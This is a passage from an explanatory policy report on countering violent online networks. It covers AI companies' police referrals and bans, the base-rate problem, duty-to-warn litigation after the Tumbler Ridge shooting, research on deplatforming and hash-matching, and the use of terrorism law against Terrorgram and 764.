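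The base rate depends heavily on which kinds of violence a company reports. One in 10 million might be a reasonable guess for mass attacks, but homicide kills hundreds of thousands of people worldwide each year, and some of the killers plan ahead. A company that also reports threats against partners and children has a much less severe base-rate problem. Its referrals could become more accurate on average even if it got no better at identifying future school shooters.

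### What OpenAI's 200 referrals reveal

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". The total is far lower than the 1,313 in the example, so OpenAI either applies a stricter standard, has a better filter, misses more planners or has fewer planners to find.

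The total number of reports isn't enough to tell which. The stricter reviewers in the table make 203 reports, 83 of them right. Suppose instead that only one user in 100 million is planning violence, and that reviewers forward 95 percent of true flags and 0.016 percent of false ones. They would also make about 203 reports, but only 11 would be right.

Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. An outsider would also want to know how many people OpenAI banned for violence without reporting them, and whether any of them later attacked someone.

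As evidence of the benefit, OpenAI linked to news reports about a cyberstalking case in Florida and a Brazilian farmer. Over two months of chats, the farmer had allegedly discussed murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, before the third quarter, so his case can't be one of the 200 from that quarter.

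His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if he was venting or making things up, he lost nearly two months of freedom because of it. ChatGPT's replies could help a court decide, since a remark can look different when the chatbot has prompted it. Companies should hand over both sides of the conversation whenever the law allows.

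OpenAI reports child exploitation on a much larger scale. According to its *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. American law requires those reports, and an illegal image is an offence in itself, whereas a violent paragraph may be part of a novel.

Police seldom approach OpenAI first in an emergency. Governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of those ten. Emergency requests can't replace OpenAI's own referrals, because the police have to know about a person before they can ask for data.

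OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymized cases and data on how well the safeguards work. The company has not committed to publishing figures on bans, referrals by country or error rates. The most valuable addition would be the outcome of each referral, showing whether police found a plan or weapons, found nothing, or never replied.

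### A low threshold or a high one

A low threshold for reporting gives the police more leads, including weak ones that they can combine with what they already know. Missing an attacker can also do much more harm than reporting an innocent person, since an attack may kill people and a false suspicion rarely does.

Suppose police in the base-rate example stop one in five of the planners they hear about. The original reviewers would then prevent about 23 attacks and the stricter ones about 17. The lower threshold prevents six more attacks but exposes 1,080 more harmless people to investigation, or about 180 for each additional attack prevented. Many people would accept 180 polite doorstep conversations to stop a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 180 armed raids or 180 detentions of 54 days. A company can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing how the police in a given country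 treat its reports, and OpenAI has users almost everywhere.

A low threshold for reporting also changes what people are willing to write. Someone with frightening thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that would have encouraged him to seek help. Others may move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can see what they write. Careful planners have the most reason to leave, so the remaining users would be less dangerous on average and a larger share of the flags would be false. How many people would leave is unknown. A small police force that receives many vague reports from abroad may also stop reading them closely.

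AI companies can sometimes take less drastic steps than calling the police, such as alerting a user's parents. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents if it closes their teenager's linked account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A mistaken alert does much less damage than a mistaken police report. But alerts reach only families that have linked their accounts, and they may reach the wrong person, since the first people to die in Tumbler Ridge were the shooter's mother and brother. A parental alert should therefore not replace a police report when the threat is serious.

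### How a ban can lose sight of a dangerous person

A ban stops one account, but it also ends the company's view of what the user does on it. The person can open another account, switch to a competitor or run a model at home. On a new account, reviewers may see a single ambiguous question with no history. The ban also warns the user that someone was reading, so they may be more guarded in the next conversation.

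Harrison Dupré reports that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged banned users to open new accounts. In April 2026, the company promised to look for returning users, which addresses this problem only within its own service.

A company would do better to decide on a police referral before it closes the account, and to record its reasons if it decides against one. The company could then keep the relevant chats for a limited time and reopen the case if the same phone number, payment card or device turns up again. If a user banned for planning violence returns, that is a good reason to review the case, though it doesn't prove intent.

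Keeping the account open would let the company continue to see what the user writes, but the company would also be serving someone it suspects of planning a murder. That seems defensible only briefly and at the request of the police. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an option between keeping an account open and banning it. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several conversations end this way. A pause keeps the user's history in one place, but a determined person can get around it as easily as a ban.

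Companies can find out how often bans fail by counting banned users who return and by checking, after an attack, whether the attacker had an earlier account that someone flagged. OpenAI learned that its ban had failed in the Tumbler Ridge case this way, after eight people had died.

### Whether companies have a duty to warn

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. The therapist in the case had told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go, but nobody warned the young woman the patient later killed.

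*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that British Columbia relies on this ruling in its lawsuit against OpenAI. No court has yet applied it to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient, has professional training and can often identify the person in danger, whereas OpenAI has more than a billion users and knows most of them only through text. Its position looks more like the therapist's once a trained reviewer has read the chats and considered calling the police, so the dispute over what the reviewers recommended matters a great deal.

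The province and a local school board filed the suit on 21 September 2026. By Sharma's count it was the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in the California federal court, after seven from families in April and 30 from survivors and witnesses on 2 September. The province wants OpenAI to repay public costs such as policing, health care and a new school. It also wants the court to order changes in how the company handles violent conversations. Its factual claims are untested. CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors launch new lawsuits against OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI executive Jason Kwon, who called it "completely untrue" that the company's staff do not prioritize safety.

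OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases so that British Columbia's courts can hear them. It argues that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The choice of court could affect the outcome and the size of any damages. Kyla Lee, in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, writes that Canadian law already recognizes a duty to warn of dangers one creates or controls, but that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has that duty in a case like this. The province's law sharply limits damages when a child is killed.

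The province also argues that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. This claim could discourage monitoring. Jeong sees a paradox here, because a company that looks for dangerous users may face heavier liability than one that never looks. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting companies that follow a documented procedure in good faith, whether or not they call the police.

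Reporting also carries legal risks. No South Korean statute requires a private platform to report plans for ordinary violent crime, and a company that volunteers a user's chats may have to prove that someone's life or safety was in urgent danger. The US Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of users' messages but makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, companies will be freer to report users, who will have less protection against careless disclosure.

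Older technology companies have long given themselves similar discretion. Google's policies allow it to give information to the authorities if it reasonably believes that this can prevent death or serious physical harm, and Meta's allow it to work with the police where there is a genuine risk of physical harm. In the European Union, by contrast, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear when this rule covers a private chatbot conversation.

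In September 2026 British Columbia's attorney general proposed changes to Canada's Criminal Code to ensure "human accountability for AI's actions". If such a law punished companies for failing to report users but not for reporting them carelessly, companies would protect themselves by reporting almost every doubtful case. In the base-rate example, reviewers who let through 1 percent of false flags instead of 0.1 percent report 12,000 harmless people to the police without catching any additional planners.

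A narrower duty would begin when a human reviewer concludes that a threat is serious and credible, and would set a deadline for deciding whether to call the police. Jeong also wants companies to fix in advance who decides and by what criteria, and to record each decision in a form that nobody can alter. With such a record, the court in California would not have to work out from competing accounts who decided against calling the police in June 2025.

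## Removing accounts and communities from platforms

Deplatforming means removing an account, group or site from an online service. A police report or a chatbot's refusal concerns one person, but social media companies, forums and messaging services can also use deplatforming to act on the places where sympathizers meet and propaganda spreads, whether or not AI helped make the propaganda.

Studies of deplatforming seem to contradict each other, largely because they measure different things. A ban may keep newcomers away from a community, make its committed members less active, or change how hostile the remaining members are. It can succeed at one and fail at another.

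### From a single post to a whole network

The smallest step a platform can take is to delete one post, but the author can then upload another. Banning the account also takes away the author's followers, though the author can open a new account. On a service built around groups, the company can close a whole group. When Reddit bans a subreddit, a forum on a single topic, the members keep their accounts but lose the forum's archive and the place where they met.

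A company can also remove a network by having its investigators work out which accounts hold it together and close them all at once, so that nobody is left to tell the others where to regroup. Several companies can do this together if the network uses all their services. If a community runs its own website, the firms that host the site, protect it from attacks or register its address can withdraw their services.

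Some measures stop short of removal. When Reddit quarantines a subreddit, the forum disappears from search results and visitors see a warning before they enter. Earlier studies found that quarantines reduced the number of newcomers but not, in the long run, toxic language, according to *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024). A quarantine also warns moderators that further restrictions may follow. The moderators of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, built a backup website after Reddit quarantined it in June 2019. Members could move to that site when Reddit stopped most of them from posting, eight months after the quarantine.

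### Fewer newcomers and casual users

The clearest evidence on newcomers comes from r/The_Donald and r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both moved from Reddit to their own websites. For *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues collected over six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one trend line to the period before Reddit acted and another to the period after, leaving out 15 days on either side because many people were still moving. The table shows the gap between the two lines on the day Reddit acted, as a share of the earlier level.

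| Daily figure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| New users | −36% | −96% |
| Active users | −63% | −81% |
| Posts | −54% | −55% |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think that banned communities that move to their own websites attract fewer newcomers mainly because they are harder to find there than on a popular platform. They advise platforms that ban communities to do so early, because a small community has fewer members to take to a new site.

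Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people online, already had its own website. In August 2022 one member falsely told the police that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders. The activist started a campaign against the forum, and on 3 September the internet company Cloudflare stopped protecting it against attacks that flood a site with traffic. Other firms followed, and the forum was completely offline for about a week in September and again in October. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) analysed the forum's ten million posts and found that activity and traffic fell by about half.

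They also report that roughly 87 percent of casual users left. This probably overstates the disruption's effect, since they seem to count everyone who had posted casually since 2013, and some of those people had surely quit long before it. The publicity also attracted people. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold when Cloudflare withdrew, though only for a few days, and almost 1,500 new users posted by the end of the year.

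Banning famous individuals also reduces their reach. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers. They measured public interest through Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which also capture interest in influencers who have moved to another platform. A year after a ban, interest was 63 percent lower on Google and 43 percent lower on Wikipedia than expected without it. Temporary bans also reduced interest. But the TCC's celebrities are the killers, and banning a fan's account does little to reduce a killer's fame.

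### Committed members often carry on elsewhere

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed 8,651 members of r/The_Donald and 286 members of r/Incels who kept their Reddit usernames when they moved to new sites. On a logarithmic average, which limits the weight of extreme cases, the two groups posted 43 and 31 percent less, respectively, after the move. Posts per active user still rose in both communities because the people who moved had already been heavy posters. The most active quarter cut their posting to about a quarter of its earlier level, so the ban doesn't seem to have energized a hard core. Part of that drop would probably have happened without the ban, since people who post unusually much in one period tend to post less in the next.

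How attached people are to a community makes a large difference to whether they follow it to another platform. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compares two subreddits whose members regrouped on Voat, an unmoderated copy of Reddit. One spread QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a secret circle of child abusers holds power. The other, r/FatPeopleHate, mocked overweight people. An estimated 20 percent of the QAnon followers left Reddit completely for Voat, compared with 4 percent of the members of r/FatPeopleHate. Monti and colleagues suggest that mocking fat people was a casual pastime, while QAnon had become part of its followers' identity.

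Bans can also supply a fringe platform with its most loyal users. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied verified users on Gettr, a copy of Twitter popular with the American far right. It compared 454 users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53 percent of the banned group were active on Gettr, against 10 percent of the others. The banned users had probably just taken their usual habits to Gettr rather than become more active, since 69 percent of those who still had Twitter accounts were active on Twitter every day.

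Closing a fringe platform may achieve even less. Parler went offline for about six weeks after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panel data on the online activity of 112,705 people. It found that rivals such as Gab and Rumble grew while Parler was offline, and that Parler's users spent no less time on fringe platforms overall.

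### Hostility tends to rise at first

Researchers usually measure hostility with software that estimates how rude a comment is. After r/The_Donald moved, the toxic share of posts mentioning its usual targets, such as Democrats and leftists, rose by 42 percent. The members whom the researchers could follow also became more toxic, so the increase wasn't only because milder people left. The researchers found no significant change in r/Incels.

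A smaller but angrier community can still produce less abuse. Posting by the r/The_Donald community fell to about 46 percent of its earlier level, and if the 42 percent rise in toxicity applied to all the remaining posts, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by about a third (0.46 × 1.42 = 0.65). That would benefit people who would otherwise have read the abuse, but it is weaker evidence about violence, because the violent users on Stormfront posted less than the others.

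Where researchers followed people for longer, the hostility often faded. New users of Kiwi Farms were more than twice as toxic as usual in the first two weeks after the disruption, but then settled down. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) covers six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organization at once. It tracks 26,359 people who had seen or reacted to those members' posts. On average, these people saw nearly half a hateful post less per day than their usual 4.9. Thomas and Wahedi checked that this was not only because the removed members' posts had gone. The people who had viewed the most posts by the removed members saw and posted more hate at first, but less than before within two months. Thomas and Wahedi work for Meta, which owns Facebook, and could see only what people did on Facebook.

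In January 2021 Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) followed 1,778 accounts over a full year. The accounts belonged to people who had taken part in a political survey, and the study estimated their politics each day from the news sites they linked to. At first these people moved away from the centre, by about the distance between the Washington Post and the more left-wing HuffPost. Later they drifted back. A matched group on Reddit did not follow this pattern, which makes it less likely that political events alone caused it. But conservatives were more likely to stop using Twitter, so part of the drift may reflect who remained. Linking to a partisan news site is also very different from supporting violence.

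Toxicity also depends on whom users encounter. In the Gettr study, people with accounts on both Gettr and Twitter were more toxic on Twitter, where they met political opponents. Toxicity scores are nearly useless for the TCC, because a fan who writes tenderly about a killer isn't being rude to anyone.

### Why Europol's second action on Telegram worked better

Europol organized two days of action against jihadist networks on Telegram, one in October 2018 and one in November 2019. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, a CREST report by Amarasingam, Maher and Winter, compares their effects using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 channels and groups. The 2018 action had only a modest effect. After the 2019 action, the number of jihadist posts and the number of people posting fell steeply and stayed low.

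The main difference was in the channels that supporters created afterwards. They created 12 after the 2018 action, which survived for 302 days on average. After the 2019 action they created 105, but these lasted only 14 days because the pressure continued. The short-lived channels had 57 posts a day, compared with fewer than five for the longer-lived ones. Their short lives were a sign that the 2019 action had succeeded, but a platform that counted only removals might have taken the large number of new channels as a sign of failure.

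The choice of target mattered too. According to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*, Telegram disabled 3,276 accounts and bots on a single day in December 2018, but an action in 2019 that closed fewer accounts caused far more disruption. The 2019 action concentrated on the distribution network of the Nashir News Agency, which published Islamic State's official propaganda. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reported soon afterwards that hundreds of Nashir channels had disappeared and not recovered.

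National police forces acted offline at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall the removals caused. Online Jihad's *The Shift in Platform Exploitation Over Time* also warns that Telegram data gathered long after the event distorts trends, partly because some material has disappeared by then. Telegram remained the most important online hub for jihadists, according to CREST's *Mapping Terrorist Exploitation*. This is consistent with the fall, since a hub can lose much of its traffic and still be the largest.

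Supporters also tried other services, including Rocket.Chat, which people can run on their own servers. *Digital Aftershocks* (Olaizola Rosenblat and Barnes, 2025) reports that violent Islamist groups had a lasting presence there by 2025. On a server that supporters control, there is no independent moderator to ask for a removal.

### What carries over to networks without leaders

Each of these communities had central leaders, core members or outlets, which the TCC lacks. Moderators chose the new websites for r/The_Donald and r/Incels and told members where to go. Kiwi Farms had an owner who kept finding new hosts, Facebook removed known core members, and Islamic State's supporters relied on Nashir. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that they did not study what happens when members scatter across many platforms, as one would expect a fandom's members to do.

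The loss of newcomers should carry over best, because it depends more on search and recommendations than on leaders. If Tumblr stops suggesting TCC blogs, fewer curious 14-year-olds will find them. But the members of r/Incels moved to an obscure website, while TCC fans have been moving from Tumblr to TikTok, where far more strangers can come across their posts. A ban on one large platform could therefore increase the fandom's reach on another, and the company that imposed the ban would see only the improvement on its own service.

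Committed fans may also be harder to discourage than one would expect from the numbers for r/FatPeopleHate. ISD describes fans who form intense one-sided relationships with dead or imprisoned killers, which makes the TCC look more like QAnon than a casual pastime. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2022) compared members of two banned subreddits who moved with members who didn't. Members' own behaviour was linked to whether they moved, while their ties to other members were linked only to whether they also stayed active on Reddit. This suggests some fans would look for a new place even if nobody led them there, although the members in the study had an obvious destination.

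Removing a core is more realistic with 764, where some people run the chats and control who gets in. The removal would have to include the backup chats, or members will immediately move to them. In the TCC, the closest thing to a core is the fans who make most of the posts. Recommending their posts less would show users fewer admiring videos, but other fans can easily take over, and there is no reason to think that the busiest fans are the most likely to attack.

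### Ban evasion and coordinated removal

A ban works only as long as the platform can recognize the person who comes back. Some members of the 764 network keep spare identities and backup channels, and they delete their accounts and change names across several services before moderators catch them. Some of their chats also display unenforced rules against gore and child abuse material, so a moderator who looks only at the rules might think the chat is well run.

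ISD recommends that platforms learn the codes members use to find each other again, and consider recognizing returning users by their internet address or device. A device fingerprint combines details such as the model, software version and settings, which together can identify a single phone. Either method can point to the wrong person, because siblings may share a tablet and a whole school may share an internet address. A match is therefore a good reason to review a new account, but not to close it automatically. When a platform counts returning users, as AI companies can also do, it should record how large an audience they have regained by the time it finds them.

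Each company usually sees only part of a network. When a 764 member moves a child from a public platform to a private chat elsewhere, the first company sees a friendly message and the second sees an account with no history. In 2025, Olaizola Rosenblat and Barnes found that violent extremists more generally split their activity in a similar way, posting publicly on X and sharing more extreme material on less visible services. If one company acts alone, the members it bans can warn the others on other platforms. Companies would do better to compare account names and invitation links first, and then act on the same day.

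Cutting off the services an extremist website needs can make it less popular, especially if the site gets no warning, according to *Bad Gateway*, a report listed by VOX-Pol. Kiwi Farms often had time to prepare. In 2021, a company that had registered the forum's web address gave it 14 days to find a replacement, and the forum carried on as before.

Even in the much larger effort of 2022, the activists mostly lost interest within weeks, while the forum's operators kept going and posted 107 announcements about outages and new addresses. Harica, a Greek organization, was a possible chokepoint because it is one of only two that issue security certificates for sites on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through special software. Harica announced in May 2023 that it would revoke the forum's certificates, received threats, and postponed the decision a day later, partly because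 the forum had so few alternatives. Vu and colleagues doubt that disruption can work for long unless someone arrests or otherwise stops the people who keep a site running. They also had no data on whether the forum's victims suffered less harassment, which was the campaign's purpose.

### Why matching known files misses AI variants

GIFCT's hash-sharing database helps companies catch copies of files that other companies have removed. For pictures, companies can use a type of hash, or fingerprint, that changes only slightly when someone crops or compresses the file.

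Suppose each picture's fingerprint consists of 256 zeros and ones, and a platform treats two pictures as the same if at most 30 of these digits differ. A resized copy of a known picture might differ in ten and would match. A newly generated picture of the same scene, with other faces and another background, could differ in about 128. Two unrelated pictures also differ in about 128, because about half the digits agree by chance. Raising the limit to 128 wouldn't solve this, because the platform would then match about half of all unrelated pictures.

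Hashing catches copies of a known picture but not new pictures on the same theme, and a supporter with an image generator can make dozens of those in an afternoon. Davey and colleagues suggested extending hashing to important extremist books and documents. That would catch copies of the original files but not a manifesto reworded by a chatbot, which is as easy to make as a new picture.

Hashes are still useful when people want one particular file, such as an attacker's own footage, or once an AI-made picture becomes popular. A shared hash could have stopped people from uploading more copies of the picture that appeared after the Southport murders, but only after a moderator had seen it and decided it broke the rules. A platform can tell that matching is becoming less effective if known hashes account for a shrinking share of what it removes while users report as much propaganda as before.

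### Judging material without a list of groups

If a company can't recognize a file or link it to a group that a government has listed as terrorist, it has to judge what the material does. Davey and colleagues distinguish between instructional material (which explains how to do something), ideological material (which argues for a worldview), and inspirational material (which stirs up hatred or pride). They then ask whether the material is violent and whether a group made it. This gives 12 combinations, and a company can set a rule for each. For instance, it could remove instructions for violence regardless of who wrote them, but leave a nonviolent political book alone.

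In 2021 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had rules that at least partly covered most material that was explicitly violent or made by a group. They had none for nonviolent material without a group behind it, which was the largest category in the Terrorgram channels. That gap is hard to close without removing lawful material. The manifesto of the 2011 Norway attacker quoted British newspaper columnists, and the Christchurch attacker saved an innocent video of the inside of a mosque from a public Facebook page. A filter trained on everything attackers had collected would learn to flag newspaper columns and videos of mosques. Davey and colleagues therefore want moderators to consider why people are sharing something and in what sort of community.

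ISD wants platforms to respond to behaviour instead. It compared ten platforms' rules, as of November 2025, with the kinds of harm that nihilistic networks cause, and concluded that most of the necessary rules existed but companies enforced them piecemeal. This is convincing for 764, because extortion and child abuse material break the rules whatever the motive, but less so for the TCC. In ISD's comparison, only X, Roblox and SoundCloud had rules that clearly covered mass violence. Tumblr, the main platform for the fandom, clearly covered it only when it targeted a protected group, such as a religious minority, and many school shooters choose their victims without regard to religion or race.

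Even a clear rule against glorifying killers would leave difficult cases. Fans of the Columbine attackers have argued over whether the massacre had 13 victims or, counting the two killers, 15. Someone can hold the second view out of pity, admiration, or both. Many fans write "Does Not Condone" on their profiles. If moderators accept this, they will spare people whose drawings and research keep the fandom going, but if they ignore it, they will ban some people who are only interested in history. Removing such communities from recommendations seems a better first step than banning them. It reduces their reach, which is the effect with the strongest evidence, and does less harm if the moderators are wrong.

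### The cost of wrongful removal

The base-rate problem with police referrals also applies to removals. If pictures that glorify attackers are a tiny share of all uploads, most of the pictures that even an accurate classifier flags will be harmless. Human reviewers can correct many of these errors, but only if the company employs enough who know the subculture. Hash-sharing can also spread a mistake, because other companies may remove the same harmless file without looking at it.

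Wrongful removals do less damage than mistaken police reports, and the company can usually reverse them. But wrongful removals can silence survivors, journalists who show extremist material to explain it, and researchers who collect it. In 764, many of those who break the rules are children whom other members are extorting. Deleting such a child's account immediately may destroy evidence and end the company's chance to help. The company should first save the evidence, as far as the law allows, and point the child to support.

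Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Olaizola Rosenblat and Barnes found that platforms monitored violent Islamist groups more aggressively than American extremists who promoted similar levels of violence. Rules based on content could reduce this imbalance if companies apply them consistently. Appeals alone won't show whether they do, because many people never appeal, probably including teenagers who fear their parents' questions. Companies should therefore recheck a random sample of removals in each language and milieu.

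Infrastructure firms find it harder to be precise because they can't remove one post and leave the rest of a site online. When Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand also lost its service because the same company hosted both. A harmless site, such as a school's, could lose service the same way. A few days before dropping Kiwi Farms, Cloudflare had argued that it should follow court orders rather than public opinion. It changed course because it saw an immediate threat to life and thought the legal process was too slow.

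## Using terrorism law against networks without members

Governments can spare companies some of these decisions by listing a network as terrorist, which most countries call designation and the UK calls proscription. Platforms and infrastructure firms then know that the network's material is unacceptable, and joining or helping the network can become a crime. But to prosecute people who don't belong to any group, prosecutors mostly need offences that one person can commit alone, or ordinary laws against abuse and extortion.

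### What a listing changes

In the UK, belonging to a proscribed group or inviting support for it can bring up to 14 years in prison. Canada doesn't punish membership itself. To commit an offence there, a person must knowingly contribute to the group's activity in order to improve its ability to carry out or facilitate terrorism, according to Argentino (2025) in *Observations From the Depths #2*. In the United States, giving money, training or one's own labour to a group on the "foreign terrorist organization" list is a crime, while the separate list of "specially designated global terrorists" mainly blocks financial dealings. An EU listing freezes assets and bans travel, according to Mehra (2026) in *The Designation of 764 Network*.

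Removing propaganda requires only a recognizable brand, whereas membership offences require a group that people can join and asset freezes require assets. In VORTEX's interview *The proscription of Terrorgram as a terrorist organisation in the UK*, Jonathan Hall, then the UK's reviewer of terrorism law, said he expected the removal of propaganda to be the main benefit of banning Terrorgram. According to the police website ProtectUK, officers can compel companies to remove or block a banned group's content for British users. Hall described something closer to a negotiation, because most platforms are abroad. His account seems more realistic for services that ignore such requests.

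British law can ban only organizations, not individuals or publications, and if someone challenges a ban, the government has to prove that the organization has central leadership. Hall said the power to ban could do "probably nothing" about a network without an identifiable core. The TCC has no leaders, so the government cannot use the power against it.

### Terrorgram after the bans and arrests

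The UK banned the Terrorgram Collective on 26 April 2024, the first time it had banned a network purely for its online content. The government argued that a core leadership directed the output and that the network's manuals helped others prepare attacks. ISD's *UK Terrorgram proscription* (2024) warned that membership would be hard to prove because followers were never formally admitted and the core might have nobody in the UK. ISD knew of only one membership conviction after earlier bans on decentralized networks, that of a teenager in Feuerkrieg Division.

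Such charges are uncommon even against conventional groups. By December 2023, 102 people had been charged in Great Britain with proscription offences as their main offence, and 61 had been convicted, according to an updated Home Office factsheet (2021). *Fury and Void* (Mehra and Hartgers, 2025) found no prosecutions for membership of Terrorgram 18 months after the ban.

The U.S. State Department can't easily list a group that has no foreign link. When it sanctioned Terrorgram in January 2025, it classed the whole collective as a "foreign person" in *Specially Designated Global Terrorist Designations of The Terrorgram Collective*. The three leaders it named lived in Brazil, Croatia and South Africa. The authorities had already arrested two other leaders, the Americans Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, in September 2024. In *Why the Terrorgram Collective Designation Matters*, Clarke, Carmichael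 and Hughes (2025) expected the listing to significantly affect cases against Americans.

Prosecutors charged Humber four months before the terrorist listing, so their case didn't depend on it. She pleaded guilty and received 30 years for soliciting hate crimes, soliciting the murder of federal officials and conspiring to give material support to terrorists, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison*. The material-support offence in her case covers help for a terrorist crime, whether or not a government has listed the people who commit it.

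A Canadian court sentenced another propagandist, Matthew Althorpe, to 20 years in March 2026. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Althorpe Sentenced for Terrorism* (2026) describes videos, images and publications he made for Terrorgram and Atomwaffen Division. Canada listed Terrorgram only in December 2025, well after it listed Atomwaffen.

There is little evidence on what has happened to Terrorgram's output since. Mehra and Hartgers couldn't tell whether the British ban had achieved anything, partly because police in Canada and the UK had already arrested several leaders. According to Raw Story's *‘Ruthless neo-Nazi terrorist’ grooms new attackers from inside jail* (2025), the US government alleged that Humber kept in touch with members and attackers from jail by letter, phone and video call. CP24's *Ontario man sentenced to 20 years after pleading guilty to terrorism charges* (2026)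 reports that the judge in Althorpe's case said Althorpe's propaganda can never be erased and will inspire more violence.

Hall was more optimistic, saying that groups operating mainly online had tended to disappear quickly after a ban, unlike the IRA. But the people who used a group's name can stay active after the name disappears. According to ISD, Terrorgram became a gathering place for several accelerationist groups, including Feuerkrieg Division, after two older forums collapsed. The UK banned Feuerkrieg Division in 2020, but its propaganda still circulated through Terrorgram. A fair test of the Terrorgram ban would therefore track the people and their material as well as the name.

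### 764 as a terrorist group or as a child-abuse network

Canada listed 764 as a terrorist entity on 10 December 2025, together with Terrorgram and the Maniac Murder Cult (MMC), a neo-Nazi network whose members must record and share their violence. Canadian law requires terrorist activity to have a political, religious or ideological purpose, at least in part. The Government of Canada (2025) describes 764's members as nihilists who want to destroy society "as an end itself" and who see violence partly as entertainment and partly as "ideological labour". This is a very broad reading of ideology, since many members seem to want little more than status.

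In most countries, prosecutors have avoided the question. Mehra finds that the overwhelming majority of cases involving the 764 network have gone to court as grooming, sextortion (using sexual images to blackmail someone), attempted murder or offences involving child abuse images. The first American terrorism charge connected with the network came only in October 2025. Ordinary law already allows very long sentences. In August 2026 a Tennessee man received 77 years for targeting young girls, a record according to CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison* (2026).

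Figures for arrests usually cover the whole of The Com, including its cybercriminals. Argentino, in *Beyond the Headlines*, counted 194 publicly known arrests in 29 countries between 2020 and 2025. Underhill (2026), in *Europol Operation Targets Online Network Exploiting Minors*, reports that a year-long operation under Europol, involving police from 28 countries, led to 30 arrests and linked 179 more people to the network. The two counts may overlap, so they can't simply be added together. The arrests show that police can find these people without a terrorist listing, but not how many more they would find with one.

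| | Terrorism law | Child-protection and extortion law |
|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must prove | A link to a listed group, or a terrorist purpose | The abuse, threat or illegal image, whatever the motive |
| What must happen first | For membership offences, a government must list the group | Nothing |
| When police can step in | Sometimes before anyone has suffered harm | Usually once someone has approached or threatened a victim |
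| Detention before charge in the UK | Up to 14 days | 24 hours, or up to 96 for serious crimes |

Prosecutors could use child-protection law against 764 from the day it began. A Texas court had convicted its founder by 2023, while Canada took almost five years from the network's start to list it as a terrorist entity. Ordinary prosecutions can also be slow. The US Department of Justice did not charge five leaders of Greggy's Cult, a forerunner of 764 active mainly between 2019 and 2021, until December 2025.

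Once police have a suspect, terrorism law often lets them act faster. Dutch police can use special investigative methods in terrorism cases on the basis of "mere indications". Canadian courts can impose a terrorism peace bond, an order restricting someone they fear may commit a terrorist offence. In October 2025, two months before Canada listed 764 as a terrorist entity, police arrested an Edmonton teenager with links to the network for breaching such an order.

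Ingram, who wants the United States to follow Canada, argues that prosecuting abusers one at a time treats 764 as random criminals and misses the network. But organized-crime law can also deal with networks. Argentino describes a British case in which the administrator of a Com group with over 6,000 members was charged with taking part in an organized crime group as well as with sexual offences against children. The organized-crime charge seems a better model for 764 than membership of a terrorist group, because the court can consider the network without deciding whether nihilism is an ideology.

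Listing 764 also changes less for platforms than listing Terrorgram does. Platforms must already remove and report child abuse images, while much accelerationist propaganda is lawful until someone ties it to a banned group. Mehra sees a stronger benefit in the EU, where listing a group entitles investigators to more help from other member states.

### When arresting central figures works

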